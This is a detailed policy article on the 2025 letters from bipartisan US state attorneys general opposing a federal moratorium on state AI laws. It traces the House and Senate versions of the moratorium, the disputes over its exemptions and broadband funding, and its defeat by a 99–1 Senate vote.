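# The 2025 letters of US state attorneys general against federal preemption of state AI laws

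## State attorneys general and the moratorium proposed in May 2025

In 2025, state attorneys general from both parties wrote twice to the leaders of Congress, asking them not to block state laws on artificial intelligence. Forty signed the first letter, dated 16 May, days after House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into a budget bill. Thirty-six signed the second, dated 25 November, when supporters of a ban were trying to add one to the annual defense bill. The dispute is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The signers had a direct stake in it because they enforce many of the laws at issue.

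### The attorneys general and their joint letters

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a state or territory. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), so most attorneys general answer to the same statewide electorate as their US senators. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. Maine's legislature chooses by secret ballot, and Tennessee's supreme court appoints the attorney general there.

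Duties vary by state, but according to NAAG, all state attorneys general issue opinions on what state law means, file briefs in the US Supreme Court and bring civil enforcement actions, which matter most here. States have broad statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices, and an attorney general can sue under them on the public's behalf. These statutes may cover a company that lies about its chatbot, even if legislators didn't have chatbots in mind. Privacy law is a newer tool. By November 2025, twenty states had comprehensive privacy statutes, and NAAG noted that most of these let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions and require companies to assess the risks of making them. When a company does business nationwide, several attorneys general often investigate it together and negotiate one settlement, which lawyers call a "multistate".

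NAAG is the nonpartisan association of these officials, 56 of them counting the District of Columbia and five territories. Former state enforcers now at the law firm Kelley Drye stress that NAAG administers joint letters and has little to do with their policy content. Under the procedure in force that May (NAAG, 2025), at least two Democratic and two Republican attorneys general had to sponsor a letter before NAAG would circulate it, and the sponsors had to give their colleagues at least ten business days to sign. Once the draft went out, any change, even a grammar fix, voided every signature and restarted the process. If at least 36 attorneys general signed, the letter went out on NAAG letterhead; otherwise, the sponsors had to send it themselves. The current version (NAAG, 2026) keeps the sponsor rule and the signature threshold.

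Thirty-six of 56 offices is a little under two-thirds, and each office must accept or decline the text as written. That pushes sponsors toward wording that a Republican in Idaho and a Democrat in California can both accept. The May letter is hard to reconcile with the ten-day rule. The bill text is dated Sunday 11 May, and the letter is dated Friday 16 May. The written procedure has no faster process, so it is not clear how the sponsors collected forty signatures within a week.

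### Replacing state rules or suspending them

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress often uses that power by writing its own rule. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, set out the options in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), two days before the date on the House text. They described "express preemption" as a uniform national standard for AI, with a clear statement that it overrides contradictory state and local rules. Companies would then have one set of rules to follow, and the public could rely on the same set.

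A moratorium suspends state rules for a period without replacing them. Frazier and Thierer proposed one as a fallback in case a national standard proved too hard to pass quickly. They cited two precedents, neither of which fits very well. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and localities from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, which is quite different from suspending protections against harm, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The moratorium in a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight restrained federal regulators, not states. Frazier and Thierer's proposal was milder than the one the House later wrote. They envisioned a "learning period" for certain new AI rules, during which states would keep enforcing their existing laws.

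Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because it would need fewer Senate votes that way. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, but a reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget bill, needs only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats. Axios (2025) observed that the process let them push through technology priorities that are normally hard to pass alone.

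The Byrd rule was an obstacle because it bars provisions without a real budgetary effect from reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to such a provision. The presiding officer then rules, on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and overturning that ruling takes 60 votes, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). Congress also passes a defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), every year, so members try to attach measures to it that would stall on their own. The advocacy piece *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late* recommended the NDAA for AI preemption on the grounds that it was "must-pass legislation".

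### The House text

The proposal was section 43201 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025). The section began with money: $500 million for the Department of Commerce to replace old computer systems with commercial AI and other automation. The moratorium came after that, in subsection (c):

> "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating"

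The moratorium would have barred states and their political subdivisions, including cities and counties, from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for "the 10-year period beginning on the date of the enactment". Legislatures could still have passed such laws, but nobody could have enforced them during that period. The subsection also made no exception for existing laws.

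The moratorium defined its terms broadly. It took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 federal statute. An AI model was a software component that uses AI technology, with computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques, to produce outputs from inputs. An AI system was any software, hardware, application or tool that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system was any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". This last definition did not require anything most people would call AI, so it could cover a landlord's tenant-screening score calculated with ordinary statistics.

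Subsection (c)(2) then listed the laws that states could still enforce:

- (A) laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy;
- (B) laws whose primary purpose and effect is to streamline licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement or similar procedures in ways that help people adopt AI;
- (C) laws that put no "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fee, or other requirement" on AI, unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same manner;
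- (D) laws that impose no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

(C) mattered most to attorneys general. A ban on deceptive trade practices looks safe from preemption because it treats AI like any other product, but a law requiring companies to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot does not, because it singles AI out. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* interprets the draft in roughly this way, as not meant to reach neutral laws such as consumer protection statutes or general privacy laws.

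The drafting left that reading open to dispute. The word "and" joins the four items, so a strict reader could argue that a law had to meet all of them, including having the promotion of AI as its primary purpose. No ordinary consumer protection statute would pass that test, so anyone defending one would have to argue that it was not a law "regulating" AI at all. A court might have accepted this, but a company facing a suit would have had good reason to argue for the strict reading.

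The committee approved the communications part of the bill, which contained the section, by 29 votes to 24 on the night of 13 May. House Republicans then revised the wording. In the later version, archived by AGORA as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), the ban covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". It also exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. This did little to help attorneys general, who mainly bring civil suits; NAAG names only Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island as states where they can prosecute any state crime. The revision kept the "and" between the main conditions. The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

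### How much state law there was

Supporters of the pause repeatedly cited the more than 1,000 AI bills of early 2025. The number is accurate as a count of bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked 1,033 over the year. NCSL also found AI bills in all 50 states, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Washington, D.C., according to Governing.

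Far fewer bills became law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), whose count is slightly broader, lists 99 enacted out of 635 in 2024, and 136 out of 1,136 in 2025 up to late November, or about 12 percent. Many of the bills also would not have troubled AI developers. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, classed only 210 of the 2025 bills as focused on industry. Fortune (2025), citing a Public Citizen tracker, reported that half the states already had laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns, most of them less than a year old. In May 2025, then, the fifty conflicting sets of state rules were mostly predicted rather than in force.

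The concern about differing state laws had some basis. Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed it while warning that a patchwork of such laws would create "a complex compliance regime". Polis later backed the pause, according to S&P Global. Frazier and Thierer also pointed to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Because many leading developers work in California, that one statute could have set terms for the whole country, regardless of how many other bills there were.

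### The case for a pause

Supporters of the moratorium made their case most fully at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 May, the day before the House vote (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, argued in a statement delivered by a colleague that state bills differed in definitions, requirements and enforcement, and that small firms would suffer most because large ones can afford the lawyers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told a Senate committee earlier that month that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

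Guthrie also tied the state laws to the federal budget in his statement. He argued that if a patchwork of state laws held back American developers, the AI tools that the Commerce Department needed might never exist or might cost taxpayers more. This was a weak justification for a ten-year ban, but a reconciliation bill required that kind of link to the budget.

Speakers at the hearing repeatedly raised competition with China. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chaired it, warned that China was "close on our heels". Marc Bhargava, an investor at the venture firm General Catalyst, estimated that many Chinese models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to the best American ones, in an exchange that the committee posted under the title *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America’s AI Opportunity*. Delay is risky when a lead is narrow, but nobody in those exchanges estimated how much delay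 state laws were causing, and Bilirakis was warning about what heavy-handed rules might do.

The remaining argument was over whether Congress would use the time to write a federal law. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said that a moratorium would let Congress develop a unified federal framework. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed at the hearing that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers, but said the ban would be "another disincentive for us to act urgently". She cited a bipartisan privacy bill that the same committee had worked on, which she said Republican leaders dropped after large technology companies lobbied against it. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the ban came with no replacement ready. The moratorium's text supports the critics on this point, because it set no deadline for a federal law and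 would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress passed one.

Supporters answered that the gap would be smaller than it looked because consumer protection law already covers AI. If so, consumers would have depended heavily on the attorneys general who enforce that law and on how courts read exemption (C).

### What the attorneys general had asked for in 2023

In June 2023, about two years before the moratorium was proposed, Phil Weiser of Colorado and 22 other attorneys general filed a comment on federal AI rules with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser urges federal agency to prioritize transparent, risk-based approach* (2023) lists their main requests: robust transparency, reliable testing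 and assessment, and government oversight and enforcement for high-risk uses. Ranking uses by risk would put the heaviest duties on systems that can do serious damage and leave most software alone.

The comment also asked for concurrent enforcement authority, meaning that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules alongside federal agencies. Both the Federal Trade Commission and the states can already sue under the federal children's online privacy law. The attorneys general based the request partly on their role as "trusted intermediaries" for consumers, a phrase that Kelley Drye quotes. The comment had 23 signatories, well under the 36 that an official NAAG letter needs. NTIA could not have granted the request, since only Congress can give states the power to enforce federal law. Still, the comment put the signatories on record in favor of a federal framework for AI, provided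 that they could help enforce it. The House text of May 2025 included neither a federal framework nor a role for the states in enforcing one.

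## The letter of 16 May 2025 and its arguments

Weiser, who had led the 2023 comment to NTIA, also led the letter to Congress. His co-leaders were Charity Clark of Vermont, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire. In it, they asked the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate to reject the moratorium outright.

### Who signed

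The signature pages carry 40 names, which match the list in the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress* (2025). The signers came from 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. Excluding the two territories, 23 were Democrats and 15 were Republicans. The thirteen states missing from the list, including Texas, Florida and Georgia, all had Republican attorneys general. The letter can fairly be called bipartisan, though every Democratic state attorney general signed it, compared with 15 of the 28 Republicans.

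Some accounts give different totals. State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs* gives 37, which counts only the states. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) gives 39, perhaps because it leaves out Raoul. PYMNTS, a business news site, gives 49, which is wrong. The Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress* refers to 40 states and places the letter after the House vote, but the letter came six days before it.

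The letter almost certainly came from NAAG, though its text never mentions the organization. Kelley Drye calls it an official NAAG policy letter, and it meets NAAG's requirements for sponsors and signatures.

### The argument

The signers first argued that states had acted on AI because Congress had not. They cited data privacy and social media as earlier examples, according to StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*. They described the resulting state laws as reasonable measures against known harms. Legislatures run by both parties had passed these laws, in some cases many years earlier, in consultation with consumers, industry and advocates.

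The signers' main argument was that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing these laws and put nothing in their place. They wrote that the bill would leave Americans "entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI", and they called a broad ban "irresponsible" while Congress itself was failing to act.

They also argued that new problems would emerge during the ten years, many of them "unforeseeable today". Supporters of the moratorium saw the same uncertainty as a reason to hold off on regulating. The R Street Institute credits the success of the early internet to Congress's decision not to solve every hypothetical problem in advance. That argument supports waiting to write rules, but the moratorium would also have stopped states from enforcing new AI rules after a harm had become obvious.

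The signers used social media as their example of the harm delay can cause. Skrmetti expanded on it a month later at a press conference with two senators, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025). He said that governments had taken a long time to address the abuses, and that faster action could have prevented real harm to children. But states were slow to act on social media even without a ten-year ban, which weakens the comparison. A better precedent is Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits. In a separate letter later in 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Weiser noted that social media companies were using it as a defense in the states' suits over children's mental health. He wrote that Congress had adopted that immunity at a very different time and for very different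 purposes.

The signers conceded that AI raises national security questions that belong to the federal government and agreed that the United States should lead the world in AI. They offered to work with Congress on a federal framework along the lines of the 2023 comment. So they did not object to federal AI law as such, which probably made the letter easier for Republicans to sign.

### The laws at stake

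The letter listed six kinds of state law:

- Laws against sexually explicit material made with AI. California, for instance, has made it a crime to generate such images of people without their consent, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*.
- Laws against deepfakes that mislead voters or consumers.
- Protections for renters when landlords use algorithms to set rents.
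- Laws against spam calls and texts.
- Laws that require basic disclosures when consumers deal with certain kinds of AI. Utah requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot in high-risk situations, such as when it asks for sensitive personal information.
- Protections for a person's identity in endorsements and other AI-generated content. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from unauthorized copying of their voices, is a law of this type.

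The moratorium would have affected these laws differently. A spam law that treats an AI voice and a recorded voice alike would probably have qualified for the exemption for generally applicable laws, but Utah's chatbot rule would not have, because it applies only to AI. The committee text available to the signers put the criminal laws on the list at risk, but the revised House version exempted them.

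In one of their best arguments, the signers also warned that the moratorium could apply to the opt-out rights and risk assessments in the states' comprehensive privacy statutes. Zweifel-Keegan had read the House text the same way in *Policy analysis*, written for IAPP before the letter. On this reading, the moratorium would have blocked the provisions on automated decisions but left the rest of each statute in force, if courts could separate the two.

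The R Street Institute conceded that "AI-specific provisions could be restricted" but thought states could avoid the problem by drafting more neutrally. It suggested that in lending, for example, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" instead of singling out AI. This advice doesn't work, because the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name. Steve Elkins, the state representative who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, predicted in IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* that the law's profiling provisions would probably be blocked even though they never mention artificial intelligence. Techniques for profiling consumers range from regression analysis to neural networks, with no obvious dividing line.

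### The footnotes

The letter's footnotes are less careful than its argument. They cite pending bills alongside laws in force, and the note on rents is a bad case. It cites bills from five states, and none of them was law on 16 May 2025:

| State | Bill | What had happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | HB 2847 | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |
| Colorado | HB 24-1057 | Failed in the Senate on 1 May 2024 |
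| New Hampshire | HB 558 | Killed in the House on 20 March 2025 |
| New Jersey | S3657 | Pending, and carried over into 2026 as S451 |
| New York | S2697 | In the Senate Judiciary Committee |

The two failed bills are the more serious mistake. The letter refers to "hundreds of existing and pending state laws", and the bills from Arizona, New Jersey and New York were at least pending. Colorado's bill had failed more than a year before the letter, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), and New Hampshire's had failed eight weeks before it, according to Plural Policy's *HB 558* (2025). Both states were among the four leading the letter, and Colorado was the lead signer's state.

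The letter's note on rent also cites section 106.145 of the Florida statutes, which requires a disclaimer on certain political advertisements made with generative AI (Florida Senate, *Use of artificial intelligence*, 2024). The letter cites the same section in its note on elections, so its appearance in the rent note is probably a copying error.

These errors don't affect the main argument, which would hold if only a few of the cited laws were in force. But they make the letter a poor guide to how much state law existed. No state regulated rent-setting software until New York passed a law that October, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), yet a reader of the letter's rent note would have thought that at least six states already did. Some cities, including San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis, had acted before New York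 did, and the moratorium would have stopped them too.

### Were ordinary laws safe?

The claim that Americans would be "entirely unprotected" was wrong as written. Federal law would still have applied, and the moratorium exempted generally applicable state laws. The R Street Institute noted that bans on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights law, product liability and ordinary court remedies would remain. It also quoted advice that was awkward for the signers. In 2024 the attorney general of Massachusetts, which signed the letter a year later, had told companies that the state's existing consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context".

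Skrmetti answered this objection at the June press conference. He granted that traditional law clearly covers some harmful uses of AI and that states "would have an argument under the exception". But he expected large technology companies to argue that the moratorium blocked any consumer protection case "if there's an AI component to the product that we're looking at". He also doubted that older laws would keep up as the products became more sophisticated.

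The broad definitions and the "and" between the exemptions gave companies some basis for arguing preemption, but a court would probably have rejected the broadest version of that argument. The R Street Institute cites the presumption against preemption, under which judges read unclear federal statutes as leaving the states' traditional powers intact. It admits that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when Congress preempts expressly.

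However, even a weak argument can help a defendant. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that a company facing state enforcement could probably go to court itself to stop it. An attorney general would then have to win on federal preemption before the court considered whether the company had deceived anyone.

Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found no cases that helped much to clarify what "generally applicable" would mean for AI, so courts would have had little to guide them. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, is neutral on paper because it bans copying an artist's voice by any technological means, but the state passed it because AI had made such copying easy. Bullock thought that four specialists might give four different answers on whether such a law was exempt, and that different courts would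 probably disagree too.

More than 140 civil rights and consumer groups made a further argument in their own letter to Congress, which StateScoop also covered. They said that without state transparency rules, regulators would often be unable to see enough of an AI system to enforce even the general laws. This seems right for discrimination cases in particular, because a ban on biased hiring does little to help a rejected applicant if nobody outside the company can find out how the software ranked people.

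Skrmetti's reply therefore holds up as a prediction of lawsuits, but it is less convincing about how they would end, because most ordinary fraud and deception cases would probably have survived.

### Rents set by algorithm

Rent-setting is a useful test because states have tried both approaches, and Skrmetti used it as an example in June. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. If competing landlords give the same software their private data and follow its recommendations, rents can rise much as they would if the landlords had met and agreed on prices.

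Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, whether by phone or through software. The federal government sued RealPage on that basis, and ten states, including Tennessee, joined the suit, according to Fortune (2025). Such a case treats software like any other means of collusion, so it fits the exemption well. Even without the exemption, the moratorium would not have blocked federal antitrust claims, because it applied only to state and local law.

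Such suits are slow, however. The federal government settled with RealPage in November 2025, but the ten states did not join the settlement. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, paid $7 million to settle with nine states. Another company, LivCor, agreed in June 2026 to pay $7 million, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Announces $7 Million Settlement with LivCor Over Rent-Pricing Manipulation*, while the case against RealPage and three property managers continued. RealPage has since argued that its federal settlement makes the states' claims moot, which the states dispute, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

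New York's statute applies to landlords who knowingly or with reckless disregard set rents on the recommendations of software that performs a "coordinating function", which roughly means pooling data from several landlords and advising them on terms. The statute treats this as an unlawful agreement under the state's antitrust law, so the state doesn't have to prove that the landlords agreed with each other.

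The moratorium would very likely have blocked that statute, because the statute singles out software that recommends rents, which is an automated decision system under the House definition. States would have lost the quick remedy, though they would still have had the slow one. A state could have tried to keep the quick remedy by banning the pooling of rival landlords' private data to recommend rents, whether done by people or software. That ban would have had a better claim to the exemption, but a company could still have contested it.

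The quick remedy is not necessarily better policy. A ban of this kind might prohibit some harmless software, and RealPage sued to block the New York law before it took effect (Bloomberg Government, *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law*, 2025). But more states have since chosen such bans. California's governor signed a law against rent-setting software in the same month as New York's, and New Jersey followed in July 2026.

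### Fifty sets of rules

The letter barely addresses the main argument for the moratorium, that differing state laws burden developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had told a House hearing that week that no agency operating in every state could comply if the 1,000 pending bills became law. Few such bills pass, but the R Street Institute cited two, in New York and Illinois, that would each have imposed its own reporting rules on AI developers and required regular outside audits.

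On 23 June, a smaller group gave a fuller answer to the worry about a patchwork of state laws. The attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont, all Democrats, wrote to the Senate leaders together with California's privacy regulator. Their letter, *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), called the worry "overstated" because states borrow from each other. California passed the first law requiring companies to report data breaches in 2002, and every state now has one. Nearly 20 states followed its 2018 consumer privacy law. California, Oregon and Texas followed Vermont in creating a register of data brokers, the companies that buy and sell personal information. Privacy regulators from seven states had also formed a group that April to coordinate their work.

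The attorneys general added that federal privacy laws often set a minimum and let states go further. They pointed out that California, which has its own medical and financial privacy statutes on top of the federal ones, still has one of the largest economies in the world.

The record on privacy is evidence that state laws can converge. It is weaker evidence that AI laws will, because the six could cite Colorado's law on high-risk systems but named no state that had copied it. Even similar laws cost a company money, because it has to check each one for differences. California's economic success does not show that its privacy rules were cheap, since nobody knows how its companies would have done without them. Neither side offered a good estimate of the cost of complying with state AI laws.

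The six also wrote that it was "highly unusual" for Congress to preempt state law without a federal law to replace it. The R Street Institute gave counterexamples, including the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which overrode state barriers to competition, and the 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes. But both industries kept a specialized federal regulator, which AI lacked.

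In a law review article on the moratorium, Hung (2026) goes further than the six and questions the assumption that uniform rules are more stable. Drawing on telecommunications, self-driving cars and data privacy, Hung argues that federal and state governments should share the work and that states should remain free to experiment.

In his separate letter later that year, however, Weiser acknowledged that state action on AI risked "a patchwork quilt of obligations and unnecessary and burdensome costs", and gave Colorado's own law as an example. He would accept Congress overriding state AI rules in most areas if it first passed a robust federal law and let state attorneys general enforce it.

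## The Senate vote of July 2025 and the letter's part in it

The letter had no visible effect in the House, which passed the bill six days later with the moratorium still in it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. The bill had passed by a single vote, so her opposition could have defeated it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, was responsible for making the moratorium comply with the Byrd rule.

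### The broadband condition

Cruz released his version on 5 June. It replaced the House's flat ten-year ban with a condition on federal funding. He added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment), the federal broadband grant program of about $42 billion, and offered the new money only to states that paused their AI rules for ten years. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). On paper this was milder than the House version, because a state could turn down the money and keep enforcing its laws.

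The main dispute of the following weeks was how free that choice would have been. Cruz's office accepted that a state that took the new money and then broke the terms might also lose its existing BEAD grant, but stressed that no state had to take the new money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the Commerce Department still had to approve each state's final broadband plan and could withhold approval until the state accepted the new money. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) sets out both positions. Arnold and Bullock concluded in a memo of 26 June that a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion of BEAD funding.

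This worried people because the new fund was small compared with the existing grants. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, it would have given each about $9 million, while the existing grants average about $760 million. A cautious state would have refused the new money on those terms, and the moratorium would then have bound fairly few states. Cantwell's objection matters because the moratorium would have reached most of the country only if states felt they had to accept.

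The Senate parliamentarian cleared the provision on 21 June, then reopened the question. On 27 June she ruled that it could stay in the bill as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). The text still let the department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepted the new money and broke the terms, without limiting this to the new money, so the issue remained open even though Cruz announced that it was "settled". The compromise that Cruz offered three days later, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full, kept those words.

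### The opposition in June

On 18 June, Cantwell held a virtual press conference with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the same committee. Each senator appeared with the attorney general of her own state and party, Nick Brown of Washington and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, both of whom had signed the May letter. Skrmetti predicted, as described earlier, that technology companies would stretch the moratorium to cover ordinary consumer protection cases. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, Brown said he thought the moratorium would block Washington's laws against deepfakes of political candidates, sharing fabricated sexual images without consent, and using forged digital likenesses to defraud people. He accepted that Congress has the power to preempt state AI law, but thought it shouldn't do so while federal law offered no protection.

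Nine days later, seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. They praised the rest of the budget bill but asked the leaders to remove the moratorium, which would have made states wait for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's disclosure law. Brian Kemp of Georgia signed, although his state's attorney general had not signed the May letter, so the governors' letter added at least one Republican state to the opposition. Bill Lee of Tennessee also signed. By then, both the governor and the attorney general of Blackburn's state, fellow Republicans, publicly opposed the moratorium.

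State legislators of both parties also campaigned against the moratorium. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who had worked at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to Congress. One of them was Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, sent Republican senators a memo opposing the provision.

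The populist right also opposed the moratorium. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators about what he called "AI amnesty". According to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, Davis also said he had texted President Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported that Trump never said anything specific about the moratorium in public. Republican senators could therefore oppose it without openly defying him.

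The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Club for Growth backed Cruz's text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects their statements. Cruz maintained that the text left technology-neutral laws alone. The National Retail Federation openly welcomed a pause on existing state AI laws as well as future ones.

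### The ELVIS Act and the five-year compromise

Blackburn's objection began with Tennessee's law on voice copying, the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), which Nashville's country music industry had championed. She was also working on a federal bill with a similar aim, the NO FAKES Act. On 21 May she chaired a Senate hearing on deepfakes, where the country singer Martina McBride testified for the bill. At the hearing, Blackburn opposed overriding laws like Tennessee's before Congress had passed a preemptive law of its own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*.

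Blackburn was open to preemption once Congress had passed its own protections, so a bargain was possible if Cruz could protect the state laws she cared about in the meantime. They announced one on Sunday 29 June.

The compromise cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It kept the exemption for generally applicable laws and added examples: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". It also replaced the disputed "and" after the exemption for laws that promote AI with "or". It did not include the exemption the House had added in May for laws that carry criminal penalties.

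Even the laws listed as examples were exempt only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily call its burden disproportionate. The institute thought it unlikely that the condition applied only to the last item in the list, judge-made common law, as Cruz's side might have argued. A comma separated the condition from the whole list, and common law is general by nature, so it is the item least likely to single out AI. The institute concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely have gone unprotected. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* reproduces this analysis with about twenty other objections.

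EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, made the same point about the ELVIS Act. A coalition of more than 130 organizations applied it to child safety laws. States had written many of these laws in response to new algorithms and AI systems, so the laws burden those systems by design. The AFL-CIO, the labor federation, objected that the compromise was worse than the earlier text in one respect, because even long-standing common law, such as negligence, would now have to pass the burden test.

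Some critics went too far in calling the exemptions meaningless, because a judge would have hesitated to conclude that Congress had listed voice and likeness laws as exempt and then withdrawn the exemption in the same sentence. But Tennessee would have had to win that argument in court, and it stood to lose broadband money if it was wrong. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, expected a great deal of litigation.

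Blackburn withdrew on Monday night, less than 24 hours after the deal. She said in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the fullest account of her reasons. The letter from the 130 organizations appears to have prompted her reversal, and she withdrew when Cruz would not remove the burden clause.

### The vote

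The Senate reached the moratorium after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, during an all-night session of votes on amendments. (The Congressional Record prints the debate under 30 June, the day the session began.) Cruz called up the compromise and then withdrew it. He told the Senate that Trump had described it to him as a terrific agreement and that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He blamed outside interests, including China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and the leader of a teachers' union.

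He then said that many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and proposed a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment striking the whole section. A voice vote would not have recorded how each senator voted, and Blackburn asked for a roll call instead. She and Cantwell sponsored the amendment, and Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski and several Democrats cosponsored it. It passed 99–1, with Cruz voting for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against it.

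The 99–1 vote to strike the moratorium is a poor measure of how unpopular it was, though supporters of state regulation have often cited it as one. By the time of the vote, the moratorium's sponsor had recommended striking it, so a senator who still favored it would have gained nothing by voting to keep it.

The contest had been much closer than the final vote. Even if every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, four Republicans had to join them. Andrews counted four, including Blackburn, who had vocally opposed the provision from the start of the Senate debate. Josh Hawley of Missouri had planned his own amendment since early June, and he, Blackburn, Collins and Murkowski also make four. Without Blackburn, the publicly declared Republican opponents were one vote short.

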